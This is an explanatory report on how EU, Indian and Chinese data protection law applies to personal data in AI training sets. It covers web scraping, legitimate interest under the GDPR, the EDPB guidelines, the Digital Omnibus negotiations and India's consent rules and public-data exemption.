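# How data localisation and privacy law shape what AI models learn and who can audit them

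## Personal data in training sets, and the laws that govern it

A large language model is a computer program that writes by predicting what should follow the text it is given. Companies train these models on enormous amounts of text, a good deal of it about real people, including their names and addresses, work histories, illnesses and arguments on defunct forums. The legal term for information about an identified or identifiable living person is personal data. The European Union, India and China all regulate what a company may do with personal data, and their rules apply to AI training even though several of the rules are older than ChatGPT.

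### From web page to model

Training begins with a training corpus, which is all the data that goes into the model. Software splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and feeds them through the model in order. At each position the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the software scores the result with a number called the loss. For a passage of N tokens x₁ … x_N, the loss is

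L = −(1/N) Σ log p(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1})

or, in words, the average of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that really did come next. A perfect prediction costs nothing and a confident wrong one costs a lot. An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, so as to lower the loss, and repeats this across the whole corpus. This first large run is pre-training. Fine-tuning comes afterwards: shorter runs on smaller sets, such as model answers to questions or records from one profession.

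A trained model is a file of numbers. A developer can distribute it without the training corpus, or delete the corpus and keep the model. But lowering the loss on a passage during training makes that passage more probable, and sometimes the model becomes able to reproduce it nearly word for word. Researchers call this memorisation, and *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* (2026) found it with personal data in models of all sizes.

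*Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) gives the typical size of a training corpus as 200 billion to 20 trillion tokens. Reading 20 trillion tokens at 250 words a minute, day and night, would take one person more than 100,000 years, so developers have to rely on software to find out what a corpus contains.

Most training text comes from the open web. The usual starting point is Common Crawl, a non-profit that copies web pages in bulk and gives the archive away. Its most frequent domains in December 2025 included Blogspot, Wikipedia, WordPress and eBay. It leaves out pages behind a login, including much of social media, but a personal blog can reveal just as much about someone.

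*A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) traces personal data through DataComp CommonPool, a dataset of 12.8 billion images with captions. The dataset is used to train image models, but it is drawn from the same Common Crawl archive used for language models. Its curators took snapshots from 2014 to 2022, extracted image links and captions, downloaded the images, removed duplicates, ran filters for toxic content and a face detector, and published a table of links that each user follows to download their own copy of the images. After this processing, the auditors still found credit card and passport numbers. They estimated that at least 136,000 images show résumés, and that the face-blurring tool had missed at least 100 million real faces. In the curators' own test the detector caught about nine faces in ten, but the dataset is so large that even this miss rate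 leaves many faces unblurred.

Site owners can use a file called robots.txt to ask crawlers to stay away. Common Crawl obeys it, and since 2023 many sites have used it to refuse AI scraping, but that was too late to keep their pages out of snapshots that ended in 2022.

Publicly accessible data can include information that nobody meant to publish. *Position: Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* (2025) reports that Common Crawl's December 2024 archive contained about 12,000 working passwords and access keys, 63% of which appeared on more than one page. These are not necessarily personal data, but they were almost certainly exposed by accident.

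Besides using text from the web, developers license text from publishers and use curated collections such as The Pile, an open corpus of about 800 gigabytes of medical papers, computer code, books and other text. A licence is an agreement with whoever owns the text, and the patients or defendants whom the text describes are not party to it.

User chats are another rich source of personal data, because people upload files and tell chatbots things they would not type into a form. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examines the privacy policies that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had in place in May 2025. All six companies appeared to train on users' chats by default, and four appeared to include children's chats. Some kept chats indefinitely. OpenAI spread the relevant terms over at least six documents. These policies show what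 the companies allow themselves to do, but any particular training run could include less.

Company records are the last big source. The best-known example is a set of about half a million emails from the collapsed energy company Enron, which became public after a US regulator investigated the company. The Pile contains a processed version, and *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) used the emails to test whether seven models trained on The Pile would output real email addresses and phone numbers. Developers also add records deliberately during fine-tuning. *The Model's Language Matters* (2025) notes that medical fine-tuning datasets typically include patient records.

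### Personal data, sensitive data and the developer

The EU, India and China define personal data in nearly the same way. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. India's *The Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023* (India Code, 2023) covers digital data about "an individual who is identifiable by or in relation to such data". Chinese law uses the term "personal information" and excludes anonymised data. Because a person can be identifiable without being named, a paragraph about the only dentist in a named village is personal data, and a filter that looks for names and phone numbers will miss it.

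EU, Chinese and Indian law differ on which personal data is sensitive and gets extra protection. The EU's list of "special categories" includes health, religion, political opinions, trade union membership, sexual orientation and biometric data that identifies someone. China's list also includes health, religion and biometrics, and adds bank accounts, location tracking and all data about children under 14. India's Act has no such list, as the law firm Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas noted in *Client Alert DPDP Bill 2023* (2023) when it was still a bill, but the government may consider how sensitive data is when it decides which companies should have heavier duties. If a scraped page mentions a man's union membership and his bank account number, the union membership is sensitive data in the EU, the account number is sensitive data in China, and neither is in India.

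Extra legal protection for sensitive data can also make that data harder to filter out of training sets. Japan has a comparable category of sensitive personal information, and *Detecting Sensitive Personal Information in Japanese Pre-Training Corpora for Large Language Models* (2026) describes an attempt to build a filter for it. The law restricts the use of the examples needed to train such a filter, so no public set of them existed, and the researchers made their own by having a language model label text.

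In this section, "developer" means the organisation that decides to train the model and answers for the data. EU law calls it a "controller", Indian law a "data fiduciary" and Chinese law a "personal information handler", and in each case the test is who decides why and how to use the data. Responsibility is less clear when something goes wrong before the data reaches the developer. Hong and colleagues describe a person who found their own medical records in LAION-5B, an older image dataset that also consists of links. One of its makers replied that the website hosting the images was responsible, since the dataset itself held none. A developer that downloads the images and trains on them has a harder time making that argument, because it has copied them and chosen what to do with them.

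### Entry, place, removal and inspection

Suppose an engineer in Lyon put a résumé on a personal website in 2016, Common Crawl copied the page, and a developer now has the copy in a training corpus.

The law first applies when personal data enters the training set. The developer needs a legal basis, a ground on which the law permits the use of personal data. Consent is one, and EU law has others that don't require it. The GDPR applies even if anyone could read the résumé, because it covers public personal data. King and colleagues note that California's privacy law mostly does not cover such data.

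Some laws also restrict where personal data can be stored or sent. If a developer's chips are in another country, training on a résumé there means sending it abroad. The EU allows this only under stated conditions, which is called a transfer restriction. China requires some organisations to keep certain data inside the country, which is data localisation in the strict sense. India's government has given itself the power to require the same of the largest processors.

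The engineer later changes careers, takes the page down and asks the developer to delete its copy. The right to erasure entitles people to this in specified circumstances. Finding one résumé among trillions of tokens is hard, and whether the right also covers a model already trained on that résumé is a separate and much more contested question.

These rules apply independently. A developer may have collected a résumé lawfully but had no right to send it abroad, or may have collected it unlawfully and later deleted everything.

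That last case raises the question of auditability, or whether anyone other than the developer can check what went into the model and whether the developer followed the rules. Removal conflicts with inspection, and not only in AI. *Finance world resets for data privacy rules, faces DPDP compliance test* (Mohan, 2026) describes how Indian law will require banks to erase customer data once its purpose ends, while money-laundering law requires them to keep transaction records for five years. The Act deals with this conflict through an exception for data that another law requires the bank to keep. AI developers have no equivalent long-standing duty to preserve a corpus for inspectors.

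### The laws and their dates

Eight legal texts matter most.

| Law | Dates | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| EU: General Data Protection Regulation | Applies since May 2018 | National data protection authorities, which coordinate through the European Data Protection Board |
| EU: AI Act | In force since August 2024; duties for general-purpose models since August 2025; enforcement powers over them since August 2026 | The European Commission's AI Office for general-purpose models; national authorities for most other systems |
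| India: Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023 and Rules 2025 | Definitions and Board since November 2025; consent managers since November 2026; core duties from May 2027 | Data Protection Board of India |
| China: Cybersecurity Law | In force since June 2017; amended version since January 2026 | Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, with the telecoms and police ministries |
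| China: Data Security Law | In force since September 2021 | Industry regulators, police and state security; CAC for online data |
| China: Personal Information Protection Law | In force since November 2021 | CAC, with other ministries in their own fields |
| China: Interim Measures on generative AI services | In force since August 2023 | CAC and partner ministries |

The European dates are still changing slightly. *Global Digital Policy Roundup* (Buza and Vaithyanathan, 2026) lists the AI Office's new powers over general-purpose models among the changes of August 2026. That same month, Morrison Foerster's *European Digital Compliance* (2026) described the Digital Omnibus, a package amending the EU's digital laws, as finalised, so an AI Act timetable from before the summer may be out of date on other points.

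India's data protection rules take effect in three stages. The information technology ministry, MeitY, set the dates in its *Digital Personal Data Protection Rules, 2025* (2025), issued that November. Definitions and the provisions founding the Board applied at once. Registration of consent managers, companies that handle people's permissions on their behalf, followed after a year. The duties that matter for training data, including consent, erasure and limits on transfer, apply after eighteen months. In January 2026, according to S.S. Rana & Co.'s *MeitY Plans To Cut Short DPDP Compliance Timeline* (2026), MeitY proposed cutting the eighteen months to twelve for the large companies it designates as "significant" data fiduciaries. That would have moved their deadline to November 2026, but on 29 November Mohan still gave May 2027 as the date of full enforcement. An order in October did clarify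 the audit duty and the consent rules for children and people with disabilities, as India Briefing's *DPDP Order 2026 Clarifies Consent and Data Audit Requirements in India* (2026) reports.

The consent-manager stage began on schedule, on 13 November 2026. Applicants must register with the Board (Verma, *DPDP Dilemma*, 2026), but the Board had nobody on it. The ministry had advertised for a chairperson and four members in May, and an official said the appointments were still not final on 14 November (Hindustan Times, *Six months on, Data Protection Board of India still without chairperson, members*, 2026). Mohan puts the top fine the Board can impose at ₹250 crore (2.5 billion rupees), more than four times what India's central bank collected from its 353 penalty cases in the 2025 financial year.

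### Who might do the checking

Regulators are the obvious auditors, but their powers differ widely between the three jurisdictions. King and colleagues report that the US Federal Trade Commission has made three companies, none of them a large language model developer, delete both the personal data they trained on and the resulting algorithms. Such orders punish the misuse, but they also destroy the material that a later auditor would need to examine.

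India's Act will require significant data fiduciaries to appoint an independent data auditor, and the Rules add a yearly audit with a report to the Board. Because the company picks the auditor, much depends on how closely the Board reads the reports.

Courts see training data when somebody sues. In King and colleagues' view, the clearest pushback against scraping as of 2025 came from copyright cases. Claimants in those cases look for books and articles, and nobody is responsible for counting personal data such as phone numbers.

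Outside researchers have produced much of the hard evidence, and they have relied on open data to do it. Hong and colleagues could examine CommonPool because it is public, and people had downloaded it more than 2 million times. They could not establish whether any popular commercial model had used it, since companies often don't disclose their training data. The Enron test also relied on open data. A model asked for a phone number will often generate a plausible but fake one, and the researchers could tell fakes from leaks only by checking each number against The Pile. Outsiders can't make that check when the training data is closed, so they may well mistake one for the other.

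The people whose data is in a training set have the most at stake but usually the least information about it. EU law lets them ask a developer what it holds about them. India's Act will give a similar right, but only against a company to which the person has given consent, so it will do little for someone whose details were scraped. LAION once ran a public website where people could search LAION-5B directly for their own pictures and captions. Strangers could also use it to gather information about them, and it is no longer online.

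## Training without consent in the European Union

The engineer from Lyon never agreed to let anyone train a model on the résumé, and EU law does not require the developer to ask. Article 6 of the GDPR lists six legal bases for using personal data. Consent must be specific and informed, and a developer that downloads billions of pages from Common Crawl has no practical way to reach the people who appear in them. The developer can't rely on a contract either, because it has none with the engineer. Companies therefore settled on legitimate interest, which Fortune's *Europe's privacy watchdogs tell AI companies what they must do* (2024) described as the vaguest of the bases and the one left when the others don't fit.

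Article 6(1)(f) sets three conditions. The developer or a third party must have a legitimate interest, using the personal data must be necessary for that interest, and the interests and fundamental rights of the people concerned must not outweigh it. The developer assesses these conditions itself before it starts using the data and must be able to show the assessment to a regulator afterwards, but it does not need prior approval.

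The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), in which the national authorities agree on common positions, has explained the test for AI twice. In Opinion 28/2024 of December 2024, it answered questions from the Irish regulator, including when a trained model counts as anonymous, and confirmed that legitimate interest can be a valid basis for training. Its *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), adopted on 7 July, apply the test to text and images that developers copy from the web. The Guidelines are still a consultation version. The feedback period ended on 30 October, and the law firm Reed Smith, in *EDPB web scraping guidelines for AI* (2026), does not expect a final text before the end of the year. EDPB guidelines are not binding law, but the national authorities that agree on them also issue the fines.

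As the law firm Sidley points out in *What Do the European Data Protection Board's Web Scraping Guidelines Mean* (2026), the Guidelines also cover companies that reuse datasets scraped by others, which is how most developers get their web text. They do not cover a company's use of data from its own services.

### Interest, necessity and balancing

The interest must be lawful, precisely described and real at the time. Few developers will fail this step, though "we may find a use for this data one day" would not be enough. The EDPB's Opinion 28/2024 gives as examples a conversational assistant, a fraud detection system and better detection of threats to computer networks. According to Reed Smith, the EDPB also accepts in the Guidelines the general development of an AI model before the developer has decided on its final use. In October 2024, the EU's Court of Justice held that a purely commercial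 interest can be legitimate if it is lawful, in a case about a Dutch tennis association that had sold members' data to sponsors.

Necessity is harder to establish. A developer has to show that the personal data serves the interest and that no less intrusive method would work equally well, such as narrower collection, pseudonymised text or synthetic data (text that a program generates to stand in for real records). Developers reply that models get better with more text, and the EDPB does not forbid training on very large volumes. But a developer can need a great deal of text without needing the phone numbers in it. The engineer's description of ten years in bridge design may teach a model something about engineering or French prose, while the home address at the top of the page teaches it nothing useful. Lack of necessity is therefore a weak objection to a whole corpus but a much better one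 to particular kinds of data within it.

The last step is the balancing test, where most of the dispute lies. Reed Smith lists the EDPB's main concerns on the side of the people concerned:

- indiscriminate collection may discourage people from speaking freely online;
- people can hardly exercise their rights once a scraper has their data;
- removing someone's data from a trained model is close to impossible;
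- people may not reasonably expect this use of their data.

Whether people can reasonably expect scraping depends on the website. *Why Europe’s new AI scraping guidelines miss the mark*, by the scraping company Zyte, quotes an EDPB example in which someone may reasonably expect it because they uploaded data to a freely accessible platform that doesn't prohibit scraping and tells its users that it may happen. In another EDPB example, users have no reason to expect scraping because the platform uses robots.txt, CAPTCHAs or a login wall and states that nobody may train AI on their data. The engineer's 2016 website fits neither example because, like most of the web at the time, it had no notice about AI and no robots.txt rule against AI crawlers. Neither side has a warning or prohibition to cite, so the outcome for such pages depends heavily on what the developer did to limit the harm.

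### The measures the Guidelines name

The EDPB considers a developer's precautions when it applies the balancing test for legitimate interest. A developer that would otherwise fail the test may pass by taking steps that reduce the risk to people, and one that takes no such steps may fail for that reason alone. The law firm Revera, in *EDPB Opens Public Consultation on Web Scraping Guidelines for Generative AI*, cites the EDPB's example of a voice-cloning tool that was trained without any safeguards and cannot rely on legitimate interest.

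| Measure | What the developer does | Applied to the engineer's website |
|---|---|---|
| Collection criteria | Decides in advance which sites, languages or topics it needs, and keeps an inventory of what it collects | A developer building a legal assistant has no reason to copy the site |
| Excluded sites | Skips sites that by their nature hold risky data, and sites that clearly oppose scraping | A robots.txt rule on the site would keep the page out of new crawls |
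| Filters | Searches the collected text for identifiers and removes them | The phone number and email address disappear, and the career history stays |
| Pseudonymisation or anonymisation | Replaces names with codes, or removes everything that could identify the person | "Person 4127" designed the bridges |
| Objection | Offers a way to opt out, ideally before collection starts | The engineer enters the domain name in a form |

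Filters like these look for text in a fixed format, such as social security numbers, so they would miss a sentence saying that the engineer left a job after a breakdown.

Anyone who holds the list linking codes to names can reverse pseudonymisation, so pseudonymised data usually remains personal data. In a free-text résumé, the employer, the dates and the name of the bridge may identify the engineer even without that list.

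The EDPB adds measures for later stages, including steps against memorisation and against users extracting training text from the finished model. Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026) objects to relying on output filters, because a filter that stops a model from printing someone's address leaves the address in the model's weights, the numbers adjusted in training. That criticism is right about where the data is, but it matters less for the balancing test, where the likelihood that someone will see the address also counts.

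### The right to object

A developer that relies on legitimate interest does not ask people for consent beforehand, but Article 21 of the GDPR lets a person object afterwards "on grounds relating to his or her particular situation". The developer must then stop using the data unless it can show compelling reasons that override the person's interests, or needs the data for a legal claim. A developer can therefore, in principle, refuse an objection to AI training, whereas the right to object to direct marketing is absolute. In Opinion 28/2024 the EDPB suggested that developers go further than Article 21 by offering an opt-out that requires no reasons, and that they leave a reasonable interval between collecting a dataset and using it so that people have time to object.

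To use the right, the engineer first has to know that a developer has the résumé. The GDPR normally requires a company to tell people when it gets their data from somewhere else, but Article 14 makes an exception where that would be impossible or take disproportionate effort. A developer relying on the exception must still make information public. Reed Smith reports that the EDPB wants this to include as complete a list of scraped sources as possible, ideally as searchable domain names with collection dates. The engineer could then quickly look up the site instead of having to write to every developer and ask.

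The developer then has to match the objection to the data. A social network can do this through the objector's account, but a scraper may receive only a name, which hundreds of people may share. The domain name is enough to match the engineer's objection to the engineer's own site, but not to the bridge company's page listing its former staff.

The right to object is most effective before training, when it can keep a person's data out of the model completely. *The Digital Omnibus and AI*, a commentary by ZTFR, calls the right largely theoretical once a model has been trained on the data, because there is no obvious way to remove one person's contribution. A later objection can still keep the data out of the next model, but its effect on the existing one depends on whether the right to erasure extends to trained models.

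### Sensitive data and the search engine ruling

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits the use of special categories of data unless one of its own exceptions applies, and legitimate interest is not one of them. A developer therefore needs both a legal basis under Article 6 and an exception under Article 9. Explicit consent is one exception, but developers can't get it for the same reason they can't get ordinary consent. Another exception covers data that people have manifestly made public about themselves. It may apply if the engineer's résumé lists a term as union representative, but it can't apply to a forum post in which somebody describes a neighbour's cancer.

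Sensitive data appears throughout the web, and the Court of Justice has interpreted the prohibition on processing it strictly. In a July 2023 judgment on Meta's use of data for advertising, it held that when a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them at the time of collection, the prohibition covers the whole set if even one item is sensitive and no exception applies. Read literally, the ruling would make any large web corpus unlawful.

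To get around this, the EDPB relies on an earlier judgment, GC and Others, from 2019. Four people had asked Google to remove links from the results for their names. One link led to a newspaper article that identified a man as public relations officer of the Church of Scientology, which reveals something about his beliefs. The French regulator sided with Google, and the case reached the Court of Justice. The Court held that the prohibition on processing sensitive data applies to search engines, but only within the framework of the operator's "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". A search engine therefore has to act when somebody asks, but doesn't have to check every page in advance.

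In the Guidelines, the EDPB considers that this reasoning "can be relevant" to a developer that collects sensitive data incidentally and residually while scraping. According to Reed Smith, to rely on it the developer must show that it did not intend to collect the data and could hardly have anticipated doing so. It must also filter before collection, delete promptly afterwards, test during development whether the model reveals the data, and monitor outputs after release. The EDPB also wants a fresh analysis for each case, so a developer cannot assume that the ruling covers it.

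Google can largely stop the harm a link causes by removing it, and the National Law Review version of the Privacy World critique argues that the Court's reasoning depended on that ability. A developer that receives a request about a trained model can't do the equivalent, which weakens the comparison with a search engine. The developer can block the output, which is closer to hiding a search result than to deleting a page. That may be enough, since a search engine doesn't delete the underlying page either, but the page is on somebody else's server, whereas the developer owns the model's weights. The GC and Others argument is plausible, but the Court of Justice has not yet applied it to AI training.

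### Meta's public posts

Meta's dispute over Facebook and Instagram posts is the best-known application of the test. In spring 2024 the company told its European users that from 26 June it would use their public posts to train AI, relying on legitimate interest. Max Schrems's privacy group noyb filed complaints in eleven countries. The Irish Data Protection Commission leads Meta's supervision because the company's European headquarters is in Dublin. Meta paused the plan on 14 June at the Commission's request, and the Commission then asked the EDPB the questions that led to Opinion 28/2024.

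In April 2025 Meta announced that it would go ahead with training on adults' public posts and comments and on people's conversations with its chatbot, but not on private messages or the accounts of users under 18. It notified users in its apps and by email, with a link to an objection form, and promised to honour every objection, which is more than Article 21 requires. In May the Irish regulator said that Meta had also improved its notices, made the form easier to use, given people more time and strengthened its filtering and de-identification of the data. Training was to begin on 27 May.

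On 23 May 2025, the Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused an application by the consumer association of North Rhine-Westphalia for an urgent injunction against Meta. The judges readily accepted that building an AI system suited to European languages and habits was a legitimate interest. The association argued that the processing was unnecessary because Meta could use less data or ask for consent, but the court found no milder method that would be equally effective for training a model of this kind.

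The balancing of interests was a closer question. Meta's plan covered posts written many years ago by people who could not have foreseen generative AI, and the posts mention relatives and colleagues who have no account and received no notice. But the court gave weight to the posts already being public, to Meta's removal of direct identifiers such as names and phone numbers, and to users' ability to object or make their posts private. For sensitive data about third parties mentioned in someone else's post, the court drew on GC and Others and took the view that the prohibition on processing it would apply once the person concerned asked for removal.

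The ruling is limited because one German court, not the Court of Justice, issued it in urgent proceedings, where courts examine the evidence only summarily. But it predates any change to the GDPR and shows that a large developer that takes precautions can win under the existing law.

A company that scrapes the web would have a harder time making the same arguments. Meta had a list of its users, could write to them and could record objections against their accounts. Those measures weighed heavily in the balancing of interests, and a scraper has none of them for the engineer in Lyon. The third parties who appear in Meta users' posts are in a position much closer to the engineer's, and Meta's case was weakest on them.

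### From Article 88c to Article 88 bis

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR to address AI training. The proposal belongs to the data part of the Digital Omnibus package; the part amending the AI Act has already become law. A new Article 88c would recognise developing and operating AI as a potential legitimate interest, subject to necessity and balancing. Digital Watch's *Proposed GDPR changes target AI development* lists data minimisation, transparency and an unconditional right to object as the Commission's safeguards. A second provision would create an exception for sensitive data that remains in AI systems when removing it isn't feasible.

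The Council, where the governments of the 27 member states negotiate, first removed the article. The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, had advised against it in a joint opinion in February. In written comments due in March, Latvia told the Council that a rule for one technology would undermine the GDPR's technological neutrality, the principle that the same rules apply whatever tool a company uses. By mid-April, the governments had explicitly rejected Article 88c in their compromise text, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*.

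The word "definitively" in that headline was out of date after about five weeks. Tar and Newman (2026) reported for the news service MLex that a compromise text of 21 May contained new language suggesting that AI developers may rely on legitimate interest. The governments had put it in a recital, one of the introductory paragraphs that explain a law without creating rights or duties. An agreement due at the end of June then fell through. *Digital Omnibus* (2026), by the Czech industry association AAVIT, lists Germany and seven other countries as having asked for more time.

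Ireland took over the Council presidency in July, and its draft of 3 September brought the rule back as an article, now numbered 88 bis. noyb published the leaked text on 21 September. Teachers' unions complained in ETUCE's *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026) that the draft had lost the Commission's safeguards on children, minimisation, transparency and objection. The draft of 2 October restored the safeguard on objection in weaker form. *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reported that it included a right to object under Article 21, which several countries had pressed for.

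The Council agreed its position on 21 October 2026, in document ST 14756/26. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it. noyb lists Germany among the supporters of the AI clause. The two accounts are compatible because Germany's written comments in August had asked for looser rules on AI, and its reported objections to the final package concerned cookies, trade secrets and the missing impact assessment.

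| | GDPR today | Commission, November 2025 | Council, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate interest for AI training | Available under Article 6(1)(f), as the EDPB has confirmed | Named in Article 88c | Named in Article 88 bis |
| Necessity and balancing | Required | Required | Required |
| Right to object | Conditional, under Article 21 | Unconditional | Conditional, under Article 21 |
| Residual sensitive data | No express exception; GC and Others by analogy | New exception where removal is not feasible | New exception for incidental data; delete it or, if that is technically impossible, keep it out of outputs and away from third parties |

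### Arguments over the AI clause

Supporters of the clause want legal certainty. The European AI Forum's *Digital Omnibus on Data* (2026) argues that the United States and China have made large-scale training easier, while European start-ups face unclear law and national regulators who enforce it differently. The *Joint Industry Letter Digital Omnibus* (2026) calls the removal of Article 88c one of the most consequential changes to the Commission's proposal and warns that a recital alone would leave each country to interpret the law its own way. *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), published on the legal blog Truth on the Market, recommends adopting both the AI clause and the exception for sensitive data.

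In *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026), the Brussels think tank CERRE welcomes several parts of the Omnibus but finds that some provisions work against their own aims. It criticises the vague phrase "where appropriate", the failure to define the "operation" of AI and the omission of third parties' interests, which Article 6(1)(f) recognises.

Among opponents, noyb's *AI* (2026) objects to the clause most strongly. Schrems calls it a "digital expropriation" of Europeans, and noyb argues that it would automatically make almost any use of personal data "in the context of AI" lawful. On that reading, the rule would cover people who never dealt with an AI company and data they entered decades ago. noyb also dismisses the Council's references to Article 21 and Article 24, which requires companies to organise their compliance, because both apply anyway. *GDPR Doesn't Need Weakening.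 It Needs Enforcing* (Dunkel, 2026) quotes a letter in which the European consumer organisation BEUC describes "a legal presumption" in favour of AI. It also quotes the joint opinion of the EDPB and the Supervisor, who considered a special clause "not necessary" and expected its wording to reduce legal certainty.

noyb is right that the two references add nothing to existing law. Its claim that the use of data would become automatically lawful is harder to sustain. As Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, explains, Article 88 bis ties the permission to Article 6(1)(f), and the balancing test comes with it. A developer that scrapes a forum for abuse survivors in defiance of its robots.txt file could still lose. The more serious worry is BEUC's. Once the legislature has named AI development as a legitimate interest, a judge weighing it against the engineer's wish to be left alone may give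 it more weight than before. Nothing in the clause requires that, and nothing prevents it.

The same balancing test limits what the industry can hope to gain from the clause. If a developer still has to justify each dataset, and a regulator can still disagree, the clause settles only whether legitimate interest is available in principle. The EDPB settled that in 2024, and the Cologne court applied it in 2025. While the clause was in dispute, ZTFR concluded that it "clarifies, but it does not transform", which seems about right for ordinary personal data in training.

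The clause could have a larger effect outside training, because it also covers the operation of AI. A firm that feeds its customers' emails to an AI assistant is operating an AI system, so it could also cite Article 88 bis. CERRE's complaint about the missing definition matters here because so much ordinary software now has an AI feature.

The Council's text gives people a clearly weaker right to object than the Commission's. The Commission's version would have required developers to accept every objection. The Council keeps today's rule, which lets a developer refuse if its reasons are strong enough. People would keep their current right, but an unconditional one would have eased the timing problem, because no one would have had to argue about reasons while the developer prepared its next training run.

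The law itself would change most for sensitive data. Developers now depend on the EDPB's cautious analogy with search engines, and Article 9 would instead give them an express exception. According to Cornelißen, the exception would cover only data that is in the corpus incidentally, as a remnant, and a developer that found such data would have to delete it. If deletion were technically impossible, the developer would have to keep the data out of outputs and not pass it on. Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR* reported in May that an earlier draft also excluded data from prompts, the text people type into an AI system. Much would depend on how hard developers have to search, because the duty to delete would be of little use if they could meet it by not searching.

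Another, less noticed change may matter as much to what data developers can buy. The Council kept the current definition of personal data, after the EDPB and many governments had opposed the Commission's narrower one. But a new Article 25a would treat pseudonymised data as not personal in the hands of a third party that can't identify the people behind it. A hospital could then replace patients' names with codes and sell the records to a developer, and the GDPR would not apply to the developer's use of them if it had no means of identifying anyone. The records would become personal data again as soon as the developer passed them to someone who could identify the patients. Free text often contains details that identify people, so a developer would have trouble showing that it can't identify them.

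None of this is law yet, and the GDPR applies unchanged until the Parliament and the Council agree. The Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027. In October, its two lead negotiators were working through more than 1,500 amendments, and they disagree about the basic aim. Marina Kaljurand, an Estonian Social Democrat, says she will accept no compromises on data protection. Aura Salla, a Finnish conservative, argues that Europe will never have leading technology companies unless it permits the use of data, and has made this her priority in the negotiations.

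## Consent and public data in India and China

Meta won in Cologne by arguing that its interest in training outweighed the interests of the people whose data it used. A developer can't make that argument under Indian or Chinese law, because neither recognises a general legitimate interest in processing personal data. The developer has to get consent or qualify for a specific exception. The relevant exception for web text covers information that is already public, but India and China define that exception differently.

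### Consent and notice in India

India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act allows a company to use personal data only with consent or for one of the "legitimate uses" listed in section 7. Reed Smith points out that this leaves out legitimate interest and contractual necessity, two legal grounds that companies in Europe often rely on.

Under India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act, consent must be free, specific, informed, unconditional and unambiguous, and the person must give it through a clear affirmative action. It covers only the data needed for the stated purpose. The Act gives the example of a telemedicine app that asks a patient for access to her phone contacts. Even if she agrees, the app may not use them, because it can provide telemedicine without them. By the same logic, an app that wants to train a model on her consultations would have to ask for that separately from her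 consent to treatment.

In India, a company must give a person notice before or along with its request for her consent. Under the Rules from MeitY, the notice must make sense on its own. It has to itemise the data, state the purpose and link to a page where she can withdraw consent as easily as she gave it. She can ask for the notice in English or any of the 22 languages listed in the Constitution. In a dispute, the company must prove that it gave notice and obtained consent. Reed Smith puts the fine for failing to obtain proper consent at about $6 million, a fifth of the fine for poor security.

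A chatbot company can meet these conditions because it has an account for each user and can ask for consent on screen. If users consent to training before the Act applies, the company may continue until they withdraw consent, but it must send them the new notice as soon as reasonably practicable. The conditions are harder to meet for users under 18, because the company needs verifiable consent from a parent.

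Most of the uses in section 7 concern the state or emergencies, such as paying benefits, obeying court orders and treating people in an epidemic. Only two matter much to developers. A company may use data that a person has volunteered for a particular purpose, but the Act's example is a pharmacy texting a receipt to a customer who asked for one, which is very different from training a model. Employers may also use staff data for employment purposes or to protect themselves from loss, and IBA's *Building AI strategies according to India's new data framework* expects this to allow many uses of AI in human resources. The Act specifically mentions preventing corporate espionage, so an employer could plausibly train a system on login records to detect it. Training a general chatbot on staff emails would be much harder to justify.

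### One scraped page under the public-data exemption

Under section 3(c)(ii), the Act does not apply to personal data that the person concerned has made public or caused to be made public, or to data that somebody else published because Indian law required it. The Act gives the example of a woman who blogs her views and makes her personal data public on social media.

Developers can use exempt data without consent or notice, and the people it describes have no rights over it under the Act. Darugar and Rajkotwala (2026), in *Publicly Available Data under the DPDP Act*, stress that the exemption has no limits on scale, purpose, duration or later use. Because India has no category of sensitive data, the exemption also covers what people post about their own health or religion.

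But the exemption depends on who published the information, and web pages mix text from many people. Suppose a scraper copies a page from a Pune teacher's blog. She writes about leaving her school after treatment for depression. A friend comments that the teacher's brother paid for the clinic. Another reader pastes in a newspaper report that names the teacher as a witness in a fraud case at the school, with a passage from the court's judgment.

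| Text on the page | Who made it public | Does the exemption apply? |
|---|---|---|
| The teacher's post | The teacher | Yes, including the part about her health |
| The friend's comment | The friend, who had no legal duty to publish it | Not to the facts about the teacher and her brother, but it does apply to what the friend reveals about herself |
| The newspaper report | The newspaper, which had no legal duty to publish it | No, unless the teacher caused the publication, for example by giving an interview |
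| The passage from the judgment | The court, if a law required it to publish | Yes on the court's own website; uncertain once others have copied it |

Even these answers are open to dispute. A developer could argue that the teacher "caused" the friend's comment to be public by leaving it on her blog, and she might reply that she never saw it. Darugar and Rajkotwala also point out that neither the Act nor the Rules explain whether a platform's default settings count as the user's choice, how long data stays public, or what happens to cached copies. If the teacher deletes her post, a copy may remain in Common Crawl, and it is unclear whether the exemption still covers that copy.

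Rizvi and Sharma, in *India's DPDP Rules 2025*, warn companies not to assume that everything visible online is exempt, since information from an employer, a platform or a news outlet may not qualify. In August 2025 the Internet and Mobile Association of India (IAMAI), an industry body, complained that data published in official records to meet a legal duty may be copied and resurface elsewhere long afterwards, which makes it difficult for AI companies to use, according to The Week's *Ambiguities in DPDP Act to publicly available data pose practical challenges* (2025).

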